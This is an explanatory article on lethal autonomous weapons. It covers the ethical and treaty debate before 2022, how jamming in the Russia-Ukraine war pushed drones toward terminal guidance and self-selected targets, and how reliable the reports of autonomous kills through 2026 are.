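# How the Russia-Ukraine war changed the debate over autonomous weapons and casualties

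## Autonomous weapons and the dispute about them before 2022

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. UN documents often call these lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Simple versions have existed for decades, mostly as guns and missiles that defend ships and bases. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have worked on drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Before the invasion, diplomats, engineers and philosophers argued largely about future machines. Defenders already expected autonomy to spare the lives of soldiers and civilians, while opponents wanted a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict others.

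### What the machine does and what the person does

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person launches it or switches it on, strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile". This profile is a stored, general description of a kind of target. The ICRC stresses that the user therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike.

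A machine can take over three different tasks, and treating them as one causes much confusion. It can navigate, as a cruise missile does when it flies to a set of coordinates. It can follow a target that a person has chosen. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (United States, 2018) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to close in on the aircraft its operator means to hit. A machine can also choose the specific target itself, without a person picking it. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and attacks the radar if the database does not list it as friendly.

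The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends only on whether the weapon chooses its target. This is not always clear, since some missiles lock on only after launch and have to find the intended object by themselves. In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States treated weapons that select targets the operator "did not know of" when activating them as a separate category. This distinction is close to the ICRC's, although the United States and the ICRC disagreed about almost everything that should follow from it.

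Human control also comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a Predator drone, for example, watches the video and decides whether to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine begins the attack while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects American warships from incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires without waiting for an order, and a sailor has seconds to intervene.

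A land-based version of Phalanx shoots down rockets and mortar shells. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin counts the Patriot air-defence system and anti-tank mines as autonomous too. So armies had accepted automatic fire long before 2022, at least against missiles, shells and vehicles. The dispute was mainly about weapons that would select people as targets or search for targets where civilians live.

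### Whose lives autonomy might save

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, was concerned about civilians. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* began with the conduct of human soldiers and drew on a US Army Surgeon General's office survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and Marines reported having mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Some 55% of the soldiers, but only 40% of the Marines, said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Anger and the loss of a team member both made mistreatment more likely.

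Arkin argued that a robot need not share these failings. It does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not fall into what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit under stress of bending new information to fit existing beliefs. Arkin cited this as a probable factor in the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

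Arkin argued that the machine would make mistakes, but fewer than people do, and that if engineers could achieve this, using such machines might even be morally required. Arkin acknowledged that this was far off. The laboratory had taken "baby-steps", testing a prototype in simulation, and had not solved problems such as telling fighters from civilians. Arkin also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, which those who cite the argument tend to forget. The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the rules, but neither it nor a simulation could show that a machine would keep them.

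The philosopher Bradley Strawser's argument concerns the lives of soldiers. In "Moral Predators" (2010), he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk. A commander who sends someone to do a good thing must not expose that person to lethal danger if a safer method would work as well, is not itself unjust and does not make the world worse. In a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser presents drones as one more step in a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies, and few people think it wrong to give a soldier a longer spear.

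This argument concerned remotely piloted aircraft and applied only in a just war, as *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes clear. Both limits matter when people apply the principle to autonomous weapons. A remote pilot is already out of the line of fire, so taking the choice of target away from that pilot makes nobody on the pilot's side safer unless, for example, the radio link fails and the alternative is to send infantry.

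In a paper submitted to the UN talks in April 2018, the United States linked the safety of soldiers to that of civilians. It argued that robots scouting ahead of a patrol reduce the danger to soldiers, and that soldiers in less danger can wait before they shoot, which protects nearby civilians. It also argued that software could search surveillance video for signs of civilians, or estimate the damage from a strike in minutes instead of days. The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it.

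Precision can clearly save lives, but a person still chooses a laser-guided bomb's target by pointing the laser. Many of the American examples likewise show machines getting better at hitting targets that someone has already picked. The paper does describe some weapons that find their own targets, such as the CBU-105, a bomb whose smaller charges detect and attack armoured vehicles, but these targets are objects with a recognisable military signature. It gives no example of the hard case, in which a machine must decide whether a person is a fighter.

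### The replies

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, wrote in 2013 that a camera or heat sensor can establish that something is a human being, but not much else. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but it does not describe a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into a recognition rule. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions in effect defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Where fighters wear no uniform, people rely on behaviour and context to identify them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a soldier who must understand a person's intentions to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening enemy. Even the Harpy, which has the much simpler task of finding radars, cannot detect whether a radar is on the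 roof of a school.

The law also forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Sharkey and Suchman split this into an easy problem, choosing the munition and aim point that will do the least damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to strike at all given what the attack might achieve and whom it might kill. A computer may well be good at the easy problem. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose work they draw on, similarly argued that rules of engagement mix legal limits with political and public-relations concerns, and that soldiers often find them vague when a real situation falls between the lawyers' categories.

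Sharkey and Suchman also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. His design included a "guilt" function, which raises a number each time the system registers an ethical violation and stops the weapon from firing once the number passes a set maximum. The system depends on human input to register violations. Sharkey and Suchman compared the function to a thermostat and suggested that renaming the variable "weapons disabler" would remove the impression of a conscience.

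The two sides were closer on the facts than their language suggested. Both accepted that the machines of the day could not reliably tell civilians from fighters. Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier to machines that would outperform soldiers. Sharkey and Suchman expected only limited progress within fifty years, in narrowly constrained circumstances, and thought human-level discrimination might never be computable. A ban that rested only on this forecast would be open to revision as the technology improved.

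In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different kind of objection, about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed. He argued that the programmer did not choose the target, that neither the programmer nor the commander who sent the weapon out could foresee the choice, and that the machine cannot meaningfully be punished. If nobody can fairly answer for such deaths, he concluded, it is wrong to use the weapon. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, called this the most important argument against killer robots but rejected it. They held that the real test is whether the technology shares out the risks of war fairly, and they thought some autonomous weapons would pass. Arkin answered that a machine is not a moral agent, so some human being must always bear responsibility for its use. That rule is easy to accept,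 but it does not tell a court which human being is responsible.

The last objection is that killing by machine denies the dead their dignity, whoever they were and however accurate the weapon. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, was stronger than critics had admitted, but defended the intuition that something would still be wrong with it. The ICRC objects that such weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Sceptics ask why this is worse than death by artillery shell, which also shows the dead little respect. The usual answer is that a person at least decided on that particular attack. Some people find this compelling and others think it irrelevant, and better sensors would not change either view.

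### The talks in Geneva

States took up these arguments under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty opened for signature in 1981 that now has 128 parties. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners like the blinding-laser protocol best as a precedent because states agreed to it before armies had used the weapon. The advantage of the CCW is that the major military powers take part, but it decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

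Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to press governments for a ban on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2021 the coalition had more than 185 member groups in 67 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and from 2017 they met as a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party. In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

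Delegations agreed on little that was more concrete. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, follows the Group through 2021 and finds it split over what existing law already requires. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that the law calls for value judgements that people may not delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could improve compliance. Most delegations wanted the phrase "human control" in the text, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept it out.

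In May 2021 the ICRC, which had until then urged states to set limits without insisting on a treaty, recommended new binding rules. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the announcement was "potentially game-changing", because earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines had owed much to the ICRC's stance. Its proposal follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the rest:

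| Tier | What the ICRC proposed |
|---|---|
| Prohibit | Weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Prohibit | Weapons designed or used to apply force against people |
| Restrict | All others, through limits on types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians, with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off |

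These rules would let a ship keep its Phalanx but bar an army from fielding a drone that hunts for soldiers, even one that never misidentified a civilian as a soldier. The proposal would therefore rule out Arkin's robot however well it worked. The definition would not cover a weapon that only follows a target its operator has picked. The ICRC (2026) was still asking for the same two prohibitions five years later.

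During 2021, delegations began to converge on the two-tier idea of prohibiting weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the others by how armies use them rather than how autonomous they are. The ICRC also wanted to keep autonomous weapons from targeting people, which some delegations could not accept. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether its proposed limits on targets were legally workable. Russia maintained that existing law was enough, and the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct.

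The dispute came to a head in December 2021, when the CCW was due to hold its five-yearly review conference. A draft report from the expert group would have given the group a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", but that wording was removed on the last day of its meeting. Stop Killer Robots, in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, blamed a small group of states including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Human Rights Watch, writing after the review conference, named Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a particular obstacle. The two campaign groups' lists differ partly because they describe different meetings, but both include Russia, India and the United States.

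Forty countries had by then called individually for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons, and dozens more had backed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. China was among the forty, but it supported only a ban on use. This support could not overcome the CCW's consensus rule. The review conference, which ended on 17 December, instructed the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Most delegations had wanted the Group to meet for fifteen or twenty days in 2022, but it was given ten. Human Rights Watch urged states to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as others had done for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

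Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Group held the first of its ten days of meetings on 7 March, and both countries participated that year.

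## How jamming led to drones that guide themselves

Most of the attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives, and a pilot flies them by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and covers events up to December 2024.

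### Where a piloted attack fails

The crew launches the drone from behind its own lines, and the pilot flies it to an area where a reconnaissance drone or an observer has reported a target. The pilot sends commands and receives video by radio. When the drone arrives, the pilot searches the video for the target, decides whether to attack, and if so steers the drone into it by hand.

Jamming drowns out these signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies. Large jammers can cut the link along a whole stretch of the flight. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone may cross the front without trouble but lose contact in the last few seconds. Ukrainian crews have suffered from their own side's jamming too, according to Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of the CSIS study.

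The last stretch of a drone's flight is difficult even without jamming, because hills and buildings can block the radio signal as the drone drops towards the ground. A second drone overhead can relay the signal, but crews do not always have one. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck doing 40 km/h moves more than 20 metres.

Many attacks therefore fail after the pilot has found the target and before the drone reaches it. A drone that could fly the last few hundred metres by itself would solve much of the problem without having to choose its own target.

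### What each remedy leaves to people

Engineers have tried to protect the pilot's link, to replace it with a cable, and to make the drone need it less. The remedies leave people with different decisions:

| Remedy | What people decide | Whether they can call off the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Switching radio frequencies | Everything, up to impact | Yes, while the radio link holds |
| Flying on a fibre-optic cable | Everything, up to impact | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
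| Navigating by camera | The target, before launch or on arrival | Only with a working link |
| Terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch | The specific target, which the pilot marks | Only with a working link, which jamming often cuts at this point |
| Software that picks targets | The area, the time and the types of target | Not once the drone is flying without a link |

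A radio that changes frequency when it meets interference forces the defender to jam a much wider band. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone with fixed frequencies, to American military requirements from the early 2010s. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone off so often that the company's reputation suffered. Changing frequency does not, however, stop hills from blocking the signal.

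A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin glass cable that unwinds as it flies. Because it doesn't use radio, it can't be jammed, and the picture stays clear all the way to the ground. Both armies used these drones in large numbers from 2024. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it is the clearest example of a way to counter jamming without taking any decisions away from the pilot.

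With camera navigation, a drone can find its position without a satellite signal. An onboard computer compares the ground below with stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones need a method like this to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border. They usually follow routes of more than 1,000 points that planners set in advance, and people also choose the targets beforehand. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator still handled most of the final approach. One operator told CSIS that each mission came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages.

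Terminal guidance takes over in the last part of the flight, where jamming causes most of the trouble. The pilot finds a truck on the screen, marks it and hands over control. Software then tracks the truck in the video and steers towards it. If the drone locks on from a kilometre away, a jammer with a range of 300 metres acts too late, because the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal. A person chose the specific truck, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

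While the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, but if it breaks, the drone carries on and the pilot may be unable to stop it. At 100 km/h, the drone takes 36 seconds to fly a kilometre, which is long enough for someone to walk up to the truck it is targeting. This risk is similar to the one artillery crews accept with every shell they fire.

The last remedy is software that recognises types of object, such as tanks or artillery. It can point out objects for the pilot to accept or reject. A crew could also give the drone an area to search and let it attack whatever matches, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The step from the first use to the second may be small, since the same software can serve both. One Ukrainian company's software recognises infantry and armoured vehicles, and also civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles helps to spare civilians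 only if a vehicle's type shows who is inside, and soldiers in this war often drive ordinary vans and pickups.

### How much machine guidance helps

CSIS estimates that 10 to 20% of drone attacks succeed without machine guidance and 70 to 80% with it. These figures come from interviews, not from a count of recorded attacks. Several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell machine guidance.

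The comparison also depends heavily on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Compared with those pilots, guidance appears to roughly double the success rate rather than raise it fivefold. Its main benefit may be to make novices useful, since soldiers can learn to operate it in half an hour to a day. CSIS adds that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine unguided ones, but this is roughly what the hit rates imply, so it adds little independent support.

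A hit also means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so the drone will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. Guidance plausibly helps a good deal, because a drone that does not need a link cannot fail by losing one, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The estimate covers drones steering towards targets that a pilot had usually confirmed, so it does not measure how well software chooses targets.

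### Reports of autonomous attacks, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, Dawes reported in *Killer robots are the future of warfare* that Ukraine was already using fully autonomous "drone hunters" to protect energy facilities from other drones. Like Phalanx, these attacked machines in the air. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, thought fully autonomous weapons might appear on the battlefield within six months. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told Dawes that people still had significant control over loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target.

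The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled SAKER SCOUT Drones in Military Operations* (2023) records that Ukraine's defence ministry cleared the Saker Scout for use that September. In October, the drone's developers told Forbes that it was attacking Russian forces autonomously, according to *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, a blog summary of the Forbes article. They said it could recognise 64 types of military object.

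The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company had confirmed testing the autonomous mode on a "small scale", that the drone attacked objects such as tanks and not people, and that there were no confirmed casualties. So the evidence that the Saker Scout attacked without oversight is its maker's word. The ministry's approval shows that soldiers were allowed to use the drone, but not which mode they used.

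The first reports about Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, gave even less detail. Ivashkiv (2023), in *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets*, cited an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russian forces began using a new version on 21 October 2023. The drone could reportedly identify different types of target, and it was not yet in widespread use. A drone with this ability may still leave its operator to choose which target to attack.

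By late 2024, dozens of Ukrainian-made AI systems were helping drones reach their targets without a pilot, according to a senior Ukrainian official. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* noted that only a small proportion of the fleet had them. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. One company was mass-producing a guidance module for FPV drones at a cost of $50 to $100.

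In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated the robots by remote control. Drone swarms, in which the aircraft communicate and divide up the work, were still limited to small experiments.

CSIS concluded from this evidence that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It defined autonomy as the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A crude drone that attacks the first vehicle it recognises could fall short of this demanding standard and still be an autonomous weapon. CSIS also said that Ukraine's systems "typically" did not find, select and attack targets by themselves, which leaves room for exceptions.

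One possible exception is a new Russian munition that appeared in 2025. Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* relays a report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that the munition has AI-guided optics. Observers first noticed it in limited strikes on Sumy that February, and later on several parts of the front. In June Ukraine's military intelligence described a drone that fits this account, the V2U, and said it could search for and select targets by itself. Both accounts come from Ukraine, and they are better evidence of what the drone could do than of how often it did so.

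Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, is a poor example of an autonomous attack, though it is sometimes cited as one. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at bombers parked on air bases. People had chosen the targets long before the trucks arrived. The service said that operators flew the drones, and that software took over along a planned route when some of them lost their signal.

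### The claim that autonomous drones have killed soldiers

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. In this account, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets in what their makers called "Terminator mode", and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the killings.

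*Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter post by Craig S. Smith, adds that Kokhanovskyy made his name and money in computer games before founding a drone start-up. He said that once the mode was on, there was no connection to the drones and no video feed. If so, any evidence of deaths must have come from elsewhere, such as another drone watching the area or soldiers who later reached the site.

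The story is technically plausible. In March 2026 Smith had examined systems that needed a person to choose the target but could then navigate, continue under jamming and finish the strike. However, the alleged test took place in the middle of the period that CSIS studied, and CSIS concluded from many interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers that the technology was not ready. The claim rests on one developer's statement, made two years after the event, about a kind of weapon in which he has a business interest. His statement is reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the killings happened as he described them.

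Small Wars Journal also states that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. A rule that broad seems hard to reconcile with the army's purchases of terminal guidance. The purchases are compatible with Ukraine's official position that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

### The newest reports

In March 2026 soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described their use of the Bumblebee, a drone made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026) says that the drone can pick out a target, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot. It also reports that, according to an analysis of the debris, a Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July had chosen its own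 target. Investigators can tell from debris that a drone carried recognition software, but they would need more evidence, such as stored flight data, to show that the software and not a pilot chose the target.

Campaigners against these weapons believed that autumn that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report from 21 November. They had a strong incentive to stress how far the weapons had spread, which makes their cautious assessment somewhat more credible. It is also consistent with the CSIS finding of two years earlier, if a few drones had begun to strike independently in the meantime.

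Twenty-nine jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs on 2 December. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jammers had cut off the satellite navigation and radio control of Russia's Shahed attack drones. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), he concluded that the drones were falling back on their own guidance and hitting essentially "anywhere". The next day, according to Skuratov's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Russia was increasingly using AI target detection in its strikes on the capital.

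Both reports rely on Beskrestnov to explain how the drones behave, so they are not fully independent. He described one program that keeps a drone searching until its fuel runs out and another that makes it strike anywhere. The second would need almost no ability to recognise a target. Ukrainian officials also disagreed about what was happening. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting the embassies of Ukraine's partners, several of which had been damaged in the preceding weeks. That would make the embassy strikes deliberate rather than random hits by jammed drones.

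Russia had another way to hit particular buildings. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, had reported in October that Russian long-range drones now carried cameras and used mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others. A pilot hundreds of kilometres away can fly a drone in such a network, and from the ground it might look much like one that is guiding itself.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited in the article, believes that Russia is using the raids on cities to calibrate its guidance. By December 2026, there were more reports of drones choosing targets than in 2024, and they described repeated use as well as single tests, though most still came from one of the warring sides.

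### Why outsiders can rarely check

Confirming such a report requires showing who or what chose the target, which usually leaves no visible trace. The same drone may fly with a pilot on one mission and without one on the next. Video of a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a pilot marked the truck or software picked it, and the explosion usually destroys the drone. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link may leave no operator's log or video feed, which also makes an unlawful attack easier to deny.

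Ukraine has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, so a soldier, a salesman and a foreign reporter can all use "autonomous" honestly and mean different things. CSIS found that Ukrainians often use the word when they mean only that nobody is on board, or that the machine can steer itself for part of the way.

Most of the people who know how well self-guiding weapons work also have a reason to exaggerate. Manufacturers want orders, and ministries may want to impress allies or worry the enemy. The person who explained the subject to LB.ua was the communications director of a company that makes drone guidance. In December 2026, the Ukrainian company Tencore promoted a 17-hour journey by its self-driving ground robots as the world's first such operation. But in an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first, and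 had not named the unit involved, according to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026).

Governments can have reasons to understate as well. Ukrainian officials would contradict their country's stated policy if they confirmed the Chasiv Yar test, but they risk nothing by blaming a Russian drone's software for hitting a block of flats. Better evidence would have to come from the drones themselves. For example, stored data from a captured drone could show that it attacked after losing its link and that nobody had marked the target. Investigators who belong to neither army would need to be able to examine that data.

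## The argument that autonomy is necessary and saves lives

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that Ukraine needs them to hold off a larger army, and that they save lives. The argument from need rarely appears in one piece, but its parts recur in what Ukrainian officials, officers and drone makers say:

1. Jamming cuts pilots off from their drones.
2. A drone that has lost its pilot usually fails unless it can guide itself.
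3. An army smaller than its enemy's cannot afford so many failures.
4. A state defending itself against invasion may therefore use autonomous weapons, and perhaps must, to protect its soldiers and citizens.

The facts about jamming are not seriously in dispute, but the phrase "guide itself" is ambiguous. It can mean steering towards a truck that a pilot has marked, or deciding which truck to hit.

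### Fedorov and other advocates

The best-known advocate is Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's digital minister and then, from January to July 2026, its defence minister. AOL's *Threat of 'killer robots' in Ukraine increasingly realistic, warns expert* quotes him calling fully autonomous weapons a "logical and inevitable next step". He told Reuters in December 2024 that Ukraine would need tens of thousands of ground robots in 2025 to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine to Deploy Drone Swarms and Thousands of Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2024).

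By July 2025 his immediate concern was protecting drone pilots from Rubicon, a Russian unit that was hunting them. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025) reports that he wanted operators to fly drones remotely from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow later. As defence minister, he told Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that the countries that had them would be protected.

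Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, said that month that robots and drones should fight wherever possible, because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers" (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He also disclosed that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. His account is better evidence than a manufacturer's because he had just run the defence ministry, but he did not say what the drone hit.

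Fedorov now has a business interest too. In September he launched "Army of Robots", a venture meant to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). In November he co-founded a company to develop anti-drone missiles (Militarnyi, 2026, *Former Defense Minister Fedorov and Lasar’s Group Founder Launch Company*). He held his opinions before he started these ventures, so the money does not explain them, but it is a reason to check his more recent claims about results.

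CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree on taking soldiers out of direct combat, which its study calls an "existential necessity" for a country with fewer people than Russia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the developer behind the reported Chasiv Yar test, would "love to operate without" Ukraine's rule that a person must verify each strike, according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*.

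Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that a ban would bind only the states willing to obey it, leaving them to face enemies who had kept the technology.

### What jamming justifies

Jamming is a much more direct argument for terminal guidance than for letting software choose targets. According to CSIS, recognition software in combat can lock on from about one kilometre away on average, and from up to two kilometres in the best conditions, well beyond the range of a portable jammer. Once the pilot has marked a target, the drone does not need to look for another.

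The case for autonomy is stronger against large jammers, which can cut a drone's link long before its target comes into view. The drone can still reach a building by navigating to coordinates that a person chose. But nobody can mark a missile launcher in advance if it keeps moving, so a drone with no link must find it alone or fail. This military need is real, but it is much narrower than the general claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary, since most attack drones in this war are short-range FPV drones.

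Both armies also responded to heavy jamming with a weapon that leaves every decision to the pilot. They struggled to make machine-learning drones work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more fibre-optic drones instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But a fibre-optic drone must take off within a cable's length of its target, which keeps a crew near the front.

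Trained people are much scarcer than drones. An attack drone can cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, so even eight or nine failed attempts on a vehicle cost less than $4,000. But one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Front-line units have 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have 30%.

These losses are a strong reason to move pilots away from the front and to make each flight more likely to hit its target. Remote piloting can move pilots back, although it still needs a link that the enemy may jam, and terminal guidance can improve the hit rate. Neither requires a machine to choose whom or what to attack.

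A state's urgent need for a weapon also does not make the weapon lawful. Military necessity, which in everyday use means whatever an army needs to win, legally permits only measures that no other rule forbids. It therefore cannot excuse an attack on civilians, however desperate the defender. Autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such. But Nasu and Korpela, who oppose a ban, point out that existing law prohibits weapons that behave unpredictably, and that knowingly using one that cannot be reliably aimed at military targets is a war crime.

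Governments at war may also be poor judges of what they need. Peter Asaro, speaking for Stop Killer Robots, told Yahoo News that in a war for survival "you become desperate for anything you can get your hands on". He warned that such countries push boundaries further than they would in peacetime. One could fairly reply that people under attack know more about their needs than people in Geneva do. Both points can be true, since a country may understand its danger well and still overrate a new weapon.

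### When there is no time for approval

Advocates' strongest argument comes from air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to detect and destroy other drones without a person approving each attack. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass raid, requiring that approval could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set beforehand. It gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible when dozens of drones arrive together and each one that gets through may hit a block of flats.

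Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). These drones are faster and harder to intercept than the propeller-driven models. Brigadier General Lebedenko, a Ukrainian deputy commander-in-chief, wants algorithms to analyse the sensor data and assign a weapon to each target, according to Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU*. He added that current systems filter out up to half of the false targets.

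Raids of this kind cause much of the civilian harm. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 civilians and injured 1,108 in October 2026, or 55% of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). An interceptor that stopped more of these missiles and drones would save lives even if it attacked each target without human approval.

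What Ukraine allows is less clear. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that still needs a person at the last step. This is hard to reconcile with the description of Octopus, unless Ukraine applies different rules to different systems or does not use Octopus as its designers intended.

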